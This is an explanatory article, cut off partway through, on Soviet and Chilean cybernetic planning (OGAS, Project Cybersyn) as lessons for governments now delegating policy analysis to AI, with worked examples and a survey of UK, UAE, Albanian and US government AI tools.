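# Lessons from cybernetic planning experiments for AI systems advising governments

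## What does it mean for a government to delegate policy choices to AI?

Cybernetic planning is the use of computers, formal models and continuous measurement to try to steer an economy or a public service. Several states tried it in the twentieth century, most ambitiously the Soviet Union and Chile, when computers were scarce and most factory data was still sent on paper. Governments have now begun to give AI systems some of the same work: reviewing evidence, predicting the effects of policies and recommending which to adopt. Computers have changed enormously since then, but much of the task is the same, so the earlier experiments are the closest we have to a record of how it works in practice.

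The task being delegated is policy optimization, which means choosing the policy that scores highest on a stated goal, given limited resources and a model of each policy's effects. A government delegates it by letting a system do part of the choosing. That part can be very small, as when a minister has a chatbot shorten a briefing, or large, as when a ministry lets software grant or refuse benefits.

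### A bus timetable in six steps

Policy optimization is a loop in which someone sets a goal, measures the present situation, builds a model, chooses a policy, carries it out, and corrects it based on the results. A small bus service can illustrate all six steps.

Suppose a town has twelve buses and two routes, and a round trip on either route takes an hour. The council's goal is to make the total time that passengers spend waiting as small as possible. For measurement it has the ticket machines, which count 600 boardings an hour on the station route and 150 on the hillside route. (They do not count people who gave up and took the car.)

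The model is a piece of arithmetic. If *n* buses run evenly spaced on a one-hour loop, one comes by every 60/*n* minutes, and a passenger who turns up at random waits half of that on average, or 30/*n* minutes. With *a* buses on the station route and *b* on the hillside route, the total waiting in each hour of service, in passenger-minutes, is

600 × 30/*a* + 150 × 30/*b*, where *a* + *b* = 12.

Of all the possible splits, running eight buses on the station route and four on the hillside route gives the lowest total waiting time, 3,375 passenger-minutes, compared with 3,750 for six and six. Station passengers then wait 3.75 minutes on average and hillside passengers 7.5. The ticket data gives no reason to prefer minimizing the total over making waits equal on both routes. If the council wanted equal waits, it would run six buses on each route, and passengers on both would wait five minutes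 on average.

Execution means giving drivers new shifts and running the buses in real traffic, where evenly spaced buses tend to bunch up. Correction means comparing passengers' actual waits with the model's predictions, and adjusting. This loop can also go wrong at the correction step. Suppose the longer wait drives away 60 of the 150 hillside passengers. The machines now count 90, and with that figure the same formula takes another bus off the hillside, leaving nine and three. The average wait there rises to ten minutes, and more people buy cars. The hillside is losing its bus service even though each step has worked as the council designed it.

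### Feedback

Feedback is information about the results of an action that shapes the next action. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and organizations. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, after the Greek word for "steersman".

The standard example of feedback is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when it rises above it. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action reduces the error. The hillside buses are an example of positive feedback, in which a change reinforces itself. Fewer passengers lead to fewer buses, which lead to even fewer passengers. Negative feedback strongly appealed to planners because a good feedback loop can work with a poor model. A thermostat has no model of the weather but still keeps a room warm, provided that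 its readings are prompt and the boiler responds.

Those two provisos are hard for a government to meet. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British reform that met neither. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the probation service and handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, on contracts that paid them for reducing reoffending. But reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the figures to any one company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offenses per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost taxpayers an extra £467 million.

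No AI had any part in this. Gilbert, who used to run data science at 10 Downing Street, uses the case to argue for bringing AI in, because probation staff could have predicted the failure and a decent process would have involved asking them. She also recalls policies that four men from the same school wrote overnight for announcement in the morning. A fair test of AI advice therefore compares it with how government works now. Still, better analysis could have fixed only part of the probation failure. A good adviser, human or machine, might have spotted beforehand that the contracts were unworkable, but neither could have shortened the two-year wait for reoffending data.

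### Four degrees of delegation

A government can delegate more or less of a policy choice to AI, on a rough scale that runs from summarizing to forecasting, recommending and deciding. In the bus town, a system that summarizes condenses the ticket counts and complaints into a page. One that forecasts predicts the waits for any split the council proposes. One that recommends suggests a split of eight and four, and one that decides changes the timetable.

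The scale sorts systems by their formal role, but a system can have more influence than its role suggests. A system that only writes summaries still determines what information its readers miss. If a busy committee approves every recommendation a system makes, the system is in effect making the decisions. It also matters whether a system chooses the policy or only applies it to individual cases. Traffic lights have directed drivers for a century, and no one thinks they govern, because people set the rules beforehand and can change them.

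### What governments do in late 2026

In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders distinguish government *by* AI, which they do not expect soon, from government *with* AI, which they think has already arrived. The public record mostly supports their view, though officials tend to announce systems a degree or two higher on the scale than the ones they actually use.

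Summarizing is the best-documented kind of delegation, and most of the British government's Humphrey tools fall into this category. London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency* describes the package ministers launched in January 2025: Consult sorts responses to public consultations, Parlex searches decades of parliamentary debate, Redbox helps prepare briefings, and Lex does legal research. By May 2026, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, the government's AI incubator had also built Minute, which transcribes meetings, and Extract, which is for urban planning. The responsible department classes Extract as a policy tool and Consult as a productivity tool. The productivity label seems to understate Consult's influence, because sorting thousands of objections into themes partly determines which ones a minister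 hears about.

A government may not learn whether an AI tool helps until long after launching it. The Department for Business and Trade tried out Redbox from December 2024 to March 2025, but its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out eighteen months after the trial ended, long enough for several generations of AI models. Anyone who uses the evaluation to decide what to buy next is relying on outdated information, much as the probation ministry was.

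Australia's industry department goes a degree further. Its official statement on AI (August 2026 version, reproduced in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*) lists "preparing draft advice or recommendations for human consideration" among its uses. Staff must review the output and remain responsible for the advice. This counts as recommending on the scale, since a person reviews each recommendation before it takes effect. How much that review adds depends on how often staff send drafts back, which can't be determined from a statement of principles.

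#### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plans for AI advice at cabinet level. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026. It would analyze their decisions in real time and give technical advice, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the system in the present tense as holding those seats. This is evidence that the system has a title, but there is little evidence here of what advice it has given or whether a minister ever changed a decision because of it.

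A second system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, followed on September 2, 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes it as 32 specialized AI advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the cabinet, then present recommendations drawn from an approved set of sources. They also follow up on how ministries carry out decisions, so the design covers forecasting, recommending and part of the correction step. Officials did not explain how it relates to the system they had announced the year before.

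At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system that may go further. It would issue cabinet decisions with support from agentic AI (AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) "within a governed framework". The stated purpose is continuity and speed. The announcement leaves open whether the AI would only prepare the paperwork, which would be clerical help, or settle routine matters between meetings, which would be the fourth degree of delegation, at the top of a national government.

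Some of this has moved past the planning stage. On September 17, the government of Abu Dhabi, the UAE's largest emirate, held its first executive council meeting with an agentic AI platform, and the tools shaped discussion of key public programs, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). In late November, the federal cabinet approved another platform, FedAI, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026), whose title quotes the government's slogan.

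#### Albania

The gap between announcement and use is especially wide in Albania. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an avatar in folk costume, as the world's first AI minister, and promised public tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (DW, 2025) reports that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution allows only natural persons as ministers.

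At the time, Diella answered questions on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. The Albanian Government counts 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents that carried Diella's digital seal. This help-desk work may be useful, but it hardly belongs on a scale of policy choice.

Diella does not yet handle tenders. In September 2026 the economy minister said she aimed to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Two months later Rama said the government was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. According to his account in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella will oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending ceilings and the evaluation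 of bids. The government's summary of the same event adds that humans will still make the decisions. Diella was originally meant to decide tenders, but fourteen months on, the plan is for it to assist the people who do.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors have accused senior officials of the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The accusations concern the officials rather than the software, but they make it harder to believe that removing people from the evaluation of bids will end corruption in tenders, because people still commission, build and maintain the system that evaluates them.

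#### The United States

American practice is more scattered, and in one area AI comes closer to making the decisions. Schneier and Sanders describe a program at the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, which pays vendors to use AI to reject requests for treatment considered wasteful. The program began in six states in January 2026, and a human clinician has to review denials. The AI applies a policy to individual patients but does not choose it. Schneier on Security also points out that the agency could have used the same technology for a different objective, such as approving necessary care as fast as possible. Choosing the objective is the same problem the bus council faced with waiting times.

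Using AI to cut the rules themselves would be a larger step. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built a tool to review some 200,000 federal regulations and identify those the law did not require, with the aim of eliminating half. Two agencies had already tried it. But the tool's selections are only recommendations. However quickly the list is made, repealing a federal regulation still normally requires public notice, a comment period and a justification that can survive in court.

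### Three earlier attempts

Most of these systems are less than two years old, too new for anyone to know how they will turn out, but the older experiments have ended and their outcomes can be studied.

The Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov began working on OGAS, a proposed network of computer centers for managing the national economy, in 1962. The Politburo rejected the full version in 1970, and ministries continued building their own separate systems.

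In 1971, Salvador Allende's government in Chile brought in the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help manage newly nationalized industry. The resulting system, Project Cybersyn, linked factories by telex to a computer in Santiago. It had been partly working for about a year when the military coup of September 1973 ended it.

The third case is a group of schemes that the political scientist James C. Scott called high modernist in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. They include Soviet collectivization from 1929 and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into planned villages in the 1970s. Few of the schemes used computers, but all depended on legibility, which means simplifying people and places into standard categories that a central authority can read and act on.

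These cases can be compared with a cabinet that has 32 AI advisors on four points: who sets the goal, what happens to measurements once rewards depend on them, whether the center can gather what people on the spot know, and who answers for errors.

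## What did Soviet cyberneticians propose, and why was it not built?

The Soviet government was planning its whole economy long before it had computers. Gosplan, the state planning agency in Moscow, drew up a yearly plan that set how much industries should make and who should receive it. Its main tool was the material balance, a two-sided table for a single product. One side listed the supply expected in the coming year from new production, imports and stocks. The other listed where that supply would go, whether to other industries, households, exports or reserves. Planners adjusted the entries until the two sides matched.

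Balancing one table is easy, but industries mostly supply each other, so a change in one table unbalances the rest. Suppose a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal to make, and mining a ton of coal uses up a tenth of a ton of steel in rails and machinery. The government asks for 100 extra tons of steel. That takes 50 more tons of coal, which takes 5 more tons of steel, which takes another 2.5 tons of coal, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at about 105.3 extra tons of steel and 52.6 of coal. A planner who stops after correcting the coal table has promised customers 5 tons more steel than the plan will supply.

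The sum takes a minute with two products, but Gosplan had many hundreds of tables, and clerks with abacuses and adding machines had time for only a few rounds of corrections before the year began. Gosplan usually closed the remaining gaps by telling factories to use less steel per machine, or by cutting deliveries to low-priority customers such as makers of consumer goods. A factory that did not get its steel then missed its own deliveries, so a small error in one table could stop production in several other industries months later.

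### Three proposals for a network

A computer could run through all the rounds if somebody got the figures to it. But until the mid-1950s it was risky to propose a cybernetic solution in public. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012), by the media scholar Benjamin Peters, recounts that a Soviet dictionary of philosophy still called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience" in 1954. Scientists rehabilitated it after Stalin's death. By 1961 the Communist Party's new program listed it among the sciences that would help build communism, according to the historian of science Slava Gerovitch's essay in Baltic Worlds, *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009).

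Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel who specialized in military computing, made the first proposal. In January 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and urged him to replace manual management of the economy with automated systems. According to *The main scientific publications*, a computer museum's page on Kitov's work, the letter sped up computer production, but the leadership ignored its main idea. Kitov wrote again that autumn to propose a network of underground military computing centers that would work on economic problems in peacetime, when the army had little for them to do. The military did not want civilian work on its machines, as Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, and Kitov lost his post and his party membership.

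In 1962 the communications engineer Aleksandr Kharkevich published an article in the party journal *Kommunist* proposing a single national communications system for telephone calls, television and computer data. He argued that it was needed because the information a country has to handle grows at least as fast as the square of its industrial capacity, so doubling capacity would at least quadruple the information. The system would also have carried planning figures, but Kharkevich offered no new method of planning. The proposal lost its main advocate when he died in 1965.

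Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, wanted to change the planning itself. In 1962 he estimated that if planning stayed on paper, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, a compilation that draws on Peters's later book. His network, which became known as OGAS in the early 1970s, had three tiers. Up to 20,000 local centers in factories and other workplaces would collect data, about 200 centers in large cities would process it, and a head center in Moscow would use the results to compile the national plan and serve the government. The system would run over existing and new telephone lines, and any point could contact any other. Glushkov expected the work to take thirty years.

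His group finished a preliminary design in 1964. The fullest account of its fate is a Moscow dissertation based on government archives, Kuteinikov (2011), *Проект общегосударственной автоматизированной системы управления советской экономикой (ОГАС) и проблемы его реализации*. The designers wanted a new state committee to run the whole network, so that no ministry would control it. They also calculated that automation would free up to a million people from accounting, planning and supply offices, who could retrain for work in production. Officials in those offices would be among the people reviewing the design.

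Glushkov made an even bolder proposal to replace money with electronic accounting, but it did not get past the first draft. Officials called it premature and ordered the preparatory papers destroyed, according to P2P Foundation.

### Computed prices as an alternative

OGAS was mainly a proposal for moving information. Balanced tables show that a plan is possible, but central planners still need a way to choose among the many possible plans. A group of mathematical economists had a method for choosing, which they thought would also let the planners give far fewer orders.

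Their method went back to 1938, when a plywood trust asked the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide its raw materials among its machines to get the most output. Kantorovich saw that many planning problems had the same form, and in 1939 he published a general way to solve them. The method, now called linear programming, maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. Kantorovich received a share of the 1975 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

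A clothing factory makes a good small example. It produces *x* coats and *y* pairs of boots. A coat takes two units of labor and one of material, while a pair of boots takes one unit of labor and three of material. The factory has 100 units of labor and 150 of material. The planners have decided that a coat is worth 3 points and a pair of boots 2. The problem is then to

maximize 3*x* + 2*y*,

with 2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 for labor and *x* + 3*y* ≤ 150 for material.

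On a graph, the two limits are straight lines that mark the edge of the area containing the plans the factory can carry out. Because the score is also a weighted sum, moving in a fixed direction changes it at a steady rate, so there is always a best plan at a corner of that area. Leaving aside the corner where the factory makes nothing, there are three corners to check.

| Coats | Pairs of boots | Labor used | Material used | Score |
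|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 30 | 40 | 100 | 150 | 170 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 100 |

The best plan is 30 coats and 40 pairs of boots. With thousands of products, there are too many corners to check them all, but some methods move from one corner to a better one and skip most of the rest.

A planner can use the same calculation to find what extra labor or material is worth. With 101 units of labor, the best plan becomes 30.6 coats and 39.8 pairs of boots (the fractions make sense if the numbers are in thousands), and the score rises from 170 to 171.4. The shadow price of labor, which is how much the best score rises with one more unit, is therefore 1.4. One more unit of material instead raises the score to only 170.2, so its shadow price is 0.2.

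A factory manager can also use shadow prices to make decisions that the plan didn't cover. Suppose the factory could make gloves, and a pair takes one unit of labor and one of material. Those resources are worth 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 points in their present use, so gloves are worth making only if the planners value a pair at more than 1.6. The manager can work this out from the two prices and the inputs each pair needs, without knowing anything about the rest of the economy.

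Economists, mostly at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963 under Nikolai Fedorenko, proposed an alternative to Glushkov's plan. The center would compute and announce prices for scarce resources, and enterprises would make many of their own decisions by seeking profit at those prices. Under Glushkov's plan, detailed data would go to Moscow and detailed instructions would come back.

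Computed prices are less useful than this suggests, though. At prices of 1.4 and 0.2, the resources in a coat are worth 3 points and those in a pair of boots 2, so both products break even. A manager who knows only the prices has no reason to make 30 coats instead of 50, so the center still has to specify quantities. The prices also hold only within a limited range. Once the factory has 300 units of labor, for example, more labor adds nothing because the material has run out. Planners also have to choose the point values, which affect the best plan. If they value boots at 1 instead of 2, the best plan is 50 coats and no boots.

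The center also has to find the right prices before it can announce them. If it finds them by solving the whole problem, it needs every factory's recipes and capacities, just as OGAS did, and factories had good reasons to misreport them. It could instead announce trial prices, collect the factories' responses and adjust, which requires less data but many rounds of messages. Either way, the economists needed a working communication system too.

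Their proposal also had a political problem. Marxist doctrine held that labor alone creates value, but a Soviet mathematician had put a price on the cloth. Another group, the liberal economists, wanted enterprises to respond to actual sales and profits and saw little need for computed prices. Glushkov later recalled them telling the government that their reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree. His own project would cost billions, which made it hard to compete.

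### How officials handled OGAS

In July 1965 the leaders of the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government, turned down the 1964 design and sent it to the Central Statistical Administration and other agencies for revision. That autumn the government adopted an economic reform that judged enterprises mainly by how much they sold. The reform also abolished the regional economic councils, which Khrushchev had created in 1957 to replace most industrial ministries. Glushkov's group had based its design on these regions, planning a computer center for each. With the ministries restored, the network would have to satisfy several dozen central agencies.

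The agencies spent the next four years on versions that suited themselves. Kuteinikov found that the statistical administration proposed a system based on its own data-processing stations, while Gosplan in effect proposed giving every ministry computers. Neither version would have automated the management of the economy. The project's official name, the "unified state network of computing centers", also lost the word "unified".

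OGAS reached the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, in the autumn of 1970. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* dates the meeting to the morning of October 1, while Kuteinikov places it between September 28 and October 8. The best-known account is Glushkov's own, which his daughter recorded in January 1982 as he was dying and which is available in English as *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*. In his telling, the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, were both away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, described a poultry farm near Minsk where a simple computer controlled lights and music so that the hens laid more eggs, and suggested automating the country's poultry farms before thinking about a national system. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, conceded that they might be making a mistake but said the full project was too revolutionary to carry out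 at that point.

This account comes from the losing side, eleven years after the event, and the detail about the hens may have been embellished. Historians also disagree about what the Politburo decided. P2P Foundation describes the meeting as a refusal of funds. Kuteinikov reads the decree that followed on October 8 as a return to the project after the agencies had spoiled it, since work on a national system resumed under Glushkov's leadership. The two readings can be reconciled because the leadership paid for more design work and many computers but did not create the independent committee that would have had authority over the ministries. Glushkov's group got a new research institute and a place under the State Committee for Science and Technology, which could not give the ministries orders.

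The scientists then compromised on a design that let ministries keep their own computer centers, alongside 200 that many users would share. It had 2,500 centers for groups of enterprises and 22,500 for individual organizations. Its estimated cost was 40 billion rubles, eight times the original 5 billion. (P2P Foundation gives 100 billion for Glushkov's request in 1970, but Kuteinikov's figures come from the project's archives and are probably more reliable.) The system would supply data and calculations to the existing management agencies and would no longer manage anything itself. The designers signed the final draft in December 1980, seventeen years after work began.

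By then the ministries had gone ahead without the shared network. Between 1966 and June 1984, Soviet organizations set up 6,900 automated management systems, more than 3,300 of them in enterprises and about 3,200 in ministries and other agencies. Most could not exchange data. Construction of the shared network began only in the late 1970s, and the state built 21 of the main centers, which served just over 2,000 enterprises and organizations. In December 1978 computers in Moscow, Riga, Kiev, Tashkent and Tomsk exchanged data, so long-distance connections were feasible. The project ended in the late 1980s, when new laws gave enterprises more freedom to set their own plans and personal computers had made the design obsolete.

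### Why it failed

A shortage of computers was part of the problem. The Soviet Union had 5,500 computers in January 1970, compared with 62,500 in the United States, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). Glushkov planned for up to 20,000 local centers. Fedorenko's institute, which was responsible for working out how to optimize the world's second-largest economy, received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school.

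The CIA mistook the cyberneticians' announcements for government policy. In 1966 it identified 350 Soviet computer centers that might become nodes of a national network, but such centers rarely had more than one computer, and none was connected to a network. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, went to the Soviet Union in 1964 to see for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find bottled champagne, Baltic Worlds reports. Observers today could just as easily make the CIA's mistake about Albania's AI minister.

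Still, the shortage cannot be the whole explanation. Glushkov had allowed thirty years for construction, and the state eventually paid for thousands of separate systems. The Soviet military had automated its air and missile defenses in the 1950s, with impressive results. When the economists asked the Ministry of Defense to share the network it was building, the ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got none, and that neither would get any if they cooperated.

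Gerovitch mostly blames the politics of information. The abstract of his article "InterNyet" (2008), reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, stresses the political side of seemingly technical proposals and how users transformed the technology. An official who controls an industry's figures has power over it, and a network that lets anyone at the center read them takes that power away. So agencies at every level slowed the reform with reviews, revisions and reorganizations until it stopped. The reformers could not bypass these agencies because they were trying to change the government "with a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined", as Gerovitch writes in a line quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020).

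Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, builds on Gerovitch's research but emphasizes competition. The Soviet state was a strict hierarchy on paper, but its ministries and institutes fought over budgets and territory like rival capitalist firms, and nobody could make them cooperate. Peters contrasts them with the American research network ARPANET, which went online in 1969 and had well-managed state subsidies and scientists who worked together, an arrangement he considers closer to socialism.

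The two explanations overlap a good deal, but they differ on what might have saved OGAS. If Peters is right, a strong patron with money and the authority to impose common standards could have got it built. If Gerovitch is right, a patron would have had to want to change who made economic decisions, which was much harder. The comparison with ARPANET does not settle this, because ARPANET was a far smaller project that let research groups share computers and took no powers from anyone. Gerovitch suggests that it may have succeeded because its goals were humble. The Soviet defense systems are also ambiguous evidence, because they both had a rich patron and threatened no ministry.

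Gerovitch seems to explain the 1965 refusal better, since the 1964 design would have put a new committee over the ministries and made a million office jobs unnecessary. Peters's account fits the following two decades, when agencies spent heavily on duplicate systems that could not exchange data. Kuteinikov also concludes that the agencies' interests were the main obstacle, although he warns that the available documents do not reveal the top leaders' motives. He adds the economist Grigory Khanin's suggestion that officials feared the network because accurate data would have exposed enormous distortions in Soviet economic statistics.

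Some of Glushkov's admirers believe that OGAS could have saved the Soviet economy. There is no way to tell, and Peters declines to guess. No Soviet government ran the economy on a plan that the network had computed, so nobody found out whether the plans would have been good or whether factories would have carried them out. Kuteinikov doubts that OGAS could have saved the economy, arguing that exact calculations would not have given enterprises a reason to work more efficiently.

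OGAS did test whether Soviet institutions would accept such a system, and they would not. They accepted thousands of computers as long as each agency controlled its own. If governments today behave the same way, a ministry will readily use AI to write its briefings and draft its advice, but will resist a system that lets the finance ministry or the cabinet office see its raw figures.

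## What did Project Cybersyn do, and what did it show?

The designers of OGAS spent almost two decades on plans, but Chile's much smaller system produced its first results in under five months. Salvador Allende became president in November 1970, promising to make the country socialist by constitutional means. By the end of 1971, his government had taken control of more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of Chile's twenty largest companies, according to the historian Eden Medina in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015).

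CORFO, the state development corporation, now had to manage these enterprises. It relied on state-appointed managers called interventors, and the parties in Allende's coalition divided the posts among themselves. Some interventors were capable, but others were unqualified or corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to listen to a manager from a rival party, as Medina (2014) recounts in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*.

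In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post at CORFO, wrote to Stafford Beer for advice. Beer was a British consultant who had worked in the steel industry and spent two decades applying cybernetics to managing companies. He arrived in Chile in November and charged $500 a day.

### The law of requisite variety

Beer started from a result that the British cybernetician Ross Ashby published in 1956. It concerns variety, which Ashby used to mean the number of different states a system can be in. Ten machines that each either run or stand idle have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Ten factories with ten such machines each have about 10³⁰, far more than any ministry could list.

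The law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a controller needs. Suppose that twelve kinds of trouble can hit a factory, that the manager has three possible responses, and that no single response gives the same result for two different troubles. However well the manager chooses, the factory will then end up with at least 12/3 = 4 different results. In general,

number of results ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

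To get the one desired result every time, this manager would need twelve responses.

A ministry can't have a response ready for every state of every factory, so Beer wanted it to leave most disturbances to people in the factory, who have more responses available, and to filter what reaches the top. He used "control" to mean a system's ability to regulate itself, and he regarded control by domination as crude and bound to fail.

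The law doesn't help anyone decide which differences matter. Cybersyn's engineers had to make many judgments about this, such as whether a factory running at 74% of capacity was, for practical purposes, in the same state as one running at 76%.

### The viable system model

Beer's viable system model is a plan for an organization that can survive changes nobody foresaw. He based it on the human nervous system, which adjusts the heart rate without conscious thought. The model has five levels, which Medina's article maps onto both a single state enterprise and CORFO as a whole.

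| Level | Function | In a state enterprise | In CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Doing the work | Individual plants | Committees for textiles, steel, forestry and other sectors |
| System 2 | Passing information between units and upward | Information office | Telex network and statistical software |
| System 3 | Running daily operations as a whole | Operations management | General management |
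| System 4 | Looking outward and planning ahead | Development management | Planners, with an operations room and an economic simulator |
| System 5 | Setting the overall direction | Interventor and board | Executive vice president |

The model is recursive, meaning each unit in System 1 has five levels of its own. A textile committee contains enterprises, an enterprise contains plants, and Beer thought the same pattern continued down to the living cell and up to the nation.

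The most important rule is that each unit deals with its own problems, and the level above steps in only if the unit fails to fix one within a set time. Beer called the warning that then goes up an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. The time limit determines how much freedom a factory has. If it is too short, officials in Santiago will interfere in minor problems such as a broken loom, and if it is too long, one factory's shortage will spread to its customers.

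Beer explained all this to Allende, a trained doctor, on November 12, 1971. In Beer's account, when he reached System 5, which he had meant for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." Allende approved the project and asked for it to be decentralized, open to workers' participation and free of bureaucracy.

### The four parts

Chile had about fifty computers, and the project could get time on only one. Beer's team therefore designed Cybersyn around telex machines, which sent typed messages over a communications network. Medina notes in *Project Cybersyn*, a summary of her research, that the state telecommunications company had 400 of these machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed. They became the basis of Cybernet, the network that linked enterprises to CORFO. Some factory managers joined partly because they would get a free telex machine.

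The statistical software, Cyberstride, checked production figures for unusual changes. Programmers at Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary version while a Chilean team worked on the permanent one. Cyberstride produced its first printout on March 21, 1972.

The economic simulator, CHECO, was supposed to let officials try a policy on a model of the economy before adopting it. The British engineer Ron Anderton built it with a simulation language associated with Jay Forrester of MIT. Early tests against national statistics gave poor results, which the team blamed on out-of-date figures. CHECO never got past the experimental stage.

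The operations room became the best-known part of Project Cybersyn. It had seven swivel chairs in a circle, with big buttons that let the occupants choose what appeared on the surrounding screens. The screens looked like computer displays but showed slides projected from behind the wall, and graphic designers had to draw every chart by hand. The team finished a prototype at the end of 1972, but the government never put it into regular use.

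### From a textile mill to an alert

Suppose an engineer from the project visits a textile mill, draws a flowchart of production and picks a few figures that should reveal trouble early. Medina counts about five per plant in her earlier article and ten to twelve per factory in her later one. The figures typically covered raw materials, energy, output and the share of workers absent, which Beer used as a measure of "social unease".

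Say the mill made 60 rolls of cloth yesterday. With its present workers, machines and supplies it could have made 80, which is its capability. If CORFO also replaced an old dyeing machine that holds up the rest of the mill, it could make 100, which is its potential. In *Brain of the Firm*, a book the team read in manuscript, Beer combined three such figures into three ratios:

- productivity = actual output / capability = 60/80 = 0.75
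- latency = capability / potential = 80/100 = 0.8
- performance = actual output / potential = 60/100 = 0.6

Performance is the other two ratios multiplied together. Because the ratios have no units, the same software can track cloth, cement and steel. They also help to show who should act. The mill's manager can raise productivity with what the mill already has, but raising latency takes investment. Productivity can fall even when nobody is working any worse. If the new dyeing machine arrives and the mill still makes 60 rolls, productivity falls from 0.75 to 0.6.

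A clerk sends the mill's figures to Santiago by telex once a day, and operators there transfer them to punched cards for the computer. Cyberstride then has to decide whether a change is real. Suppose productivity has stayed near 0.75 for weeks and suddenly drops to 0.6. A power cut would cause one bad day, while a yarn shortage would cause a lasting drop. After one low figure, the program might put the chance of a lasting drop at 10%. Suppose the next day's figure is just as low, and that such a figure is 50% likely after a lasting drop but only 1% likely after a single bad day. The chance of a lasting drop is now

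(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85.

This is Bayesian forecasting, which updates the odds of rival explanations as data comes in. The real program compared several explanations, including a one-off anomaly, a sudden step and a steady trend.

Under Beer's design, the mill's interventor would get the first alert and have a set time to deal with it. If the figure stayed low, the alert would go to the textile committee, then to CORFO's general management, and finally to senior officials in the operations room. Cybersyn summarized and forecast, but it would never propose a remedy, so people had to work out what to do.

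The working system departed from this design in two ways. First, the data arrived late. The team moved to a less busy computer when processing delays on the first one passed 48 hours, and managers often needed reminding to send their figures at all. In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022), the project's director, Raúl Espejo, recalls delays of a few days, which the team called "almost real time". The statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes in his notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022) that Cyberstride failed completely at catching problems early. That seems right for a mill, where the manager would usually know about a yarn shortage before the computer flagged it.

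The other departure was that factories didn't get time to fix a problem themselves before CORFO learned of it. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered sending results straight to CORFO without notifying the interventors. Telexes that Medina found for her book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) show alerts going to the enterprise, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time. The two accounts differ on whether the factory was alerted, but in both, CORFO was alerted immediately.

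### The October strike

In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike against the government. It grew to include 40,000 drivers, as well as shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations. Food, fuel and raw materials stopped moving.

Flores proposed a command center in the presidential palace to bring together ministers, party leaders and union representatives. Specialized centers for transport, energy, industry, health and other fields reported to it by telex and a private telephone network. CORFO's telex room was the center for industry, with twenty machines running at once. About 2,000 telex messages a day came in from across the country.

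An interventor running out of fuel could message the sector committee, which would ask other enterprises whether they had any to spare. Officials could also use the network to find out which roads were open and where they had a truck available. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the network let the government coordinate about 200 loyal trucks against the 40,000 on strike. He also valued the written record, which let officials see where they had made mistakes.

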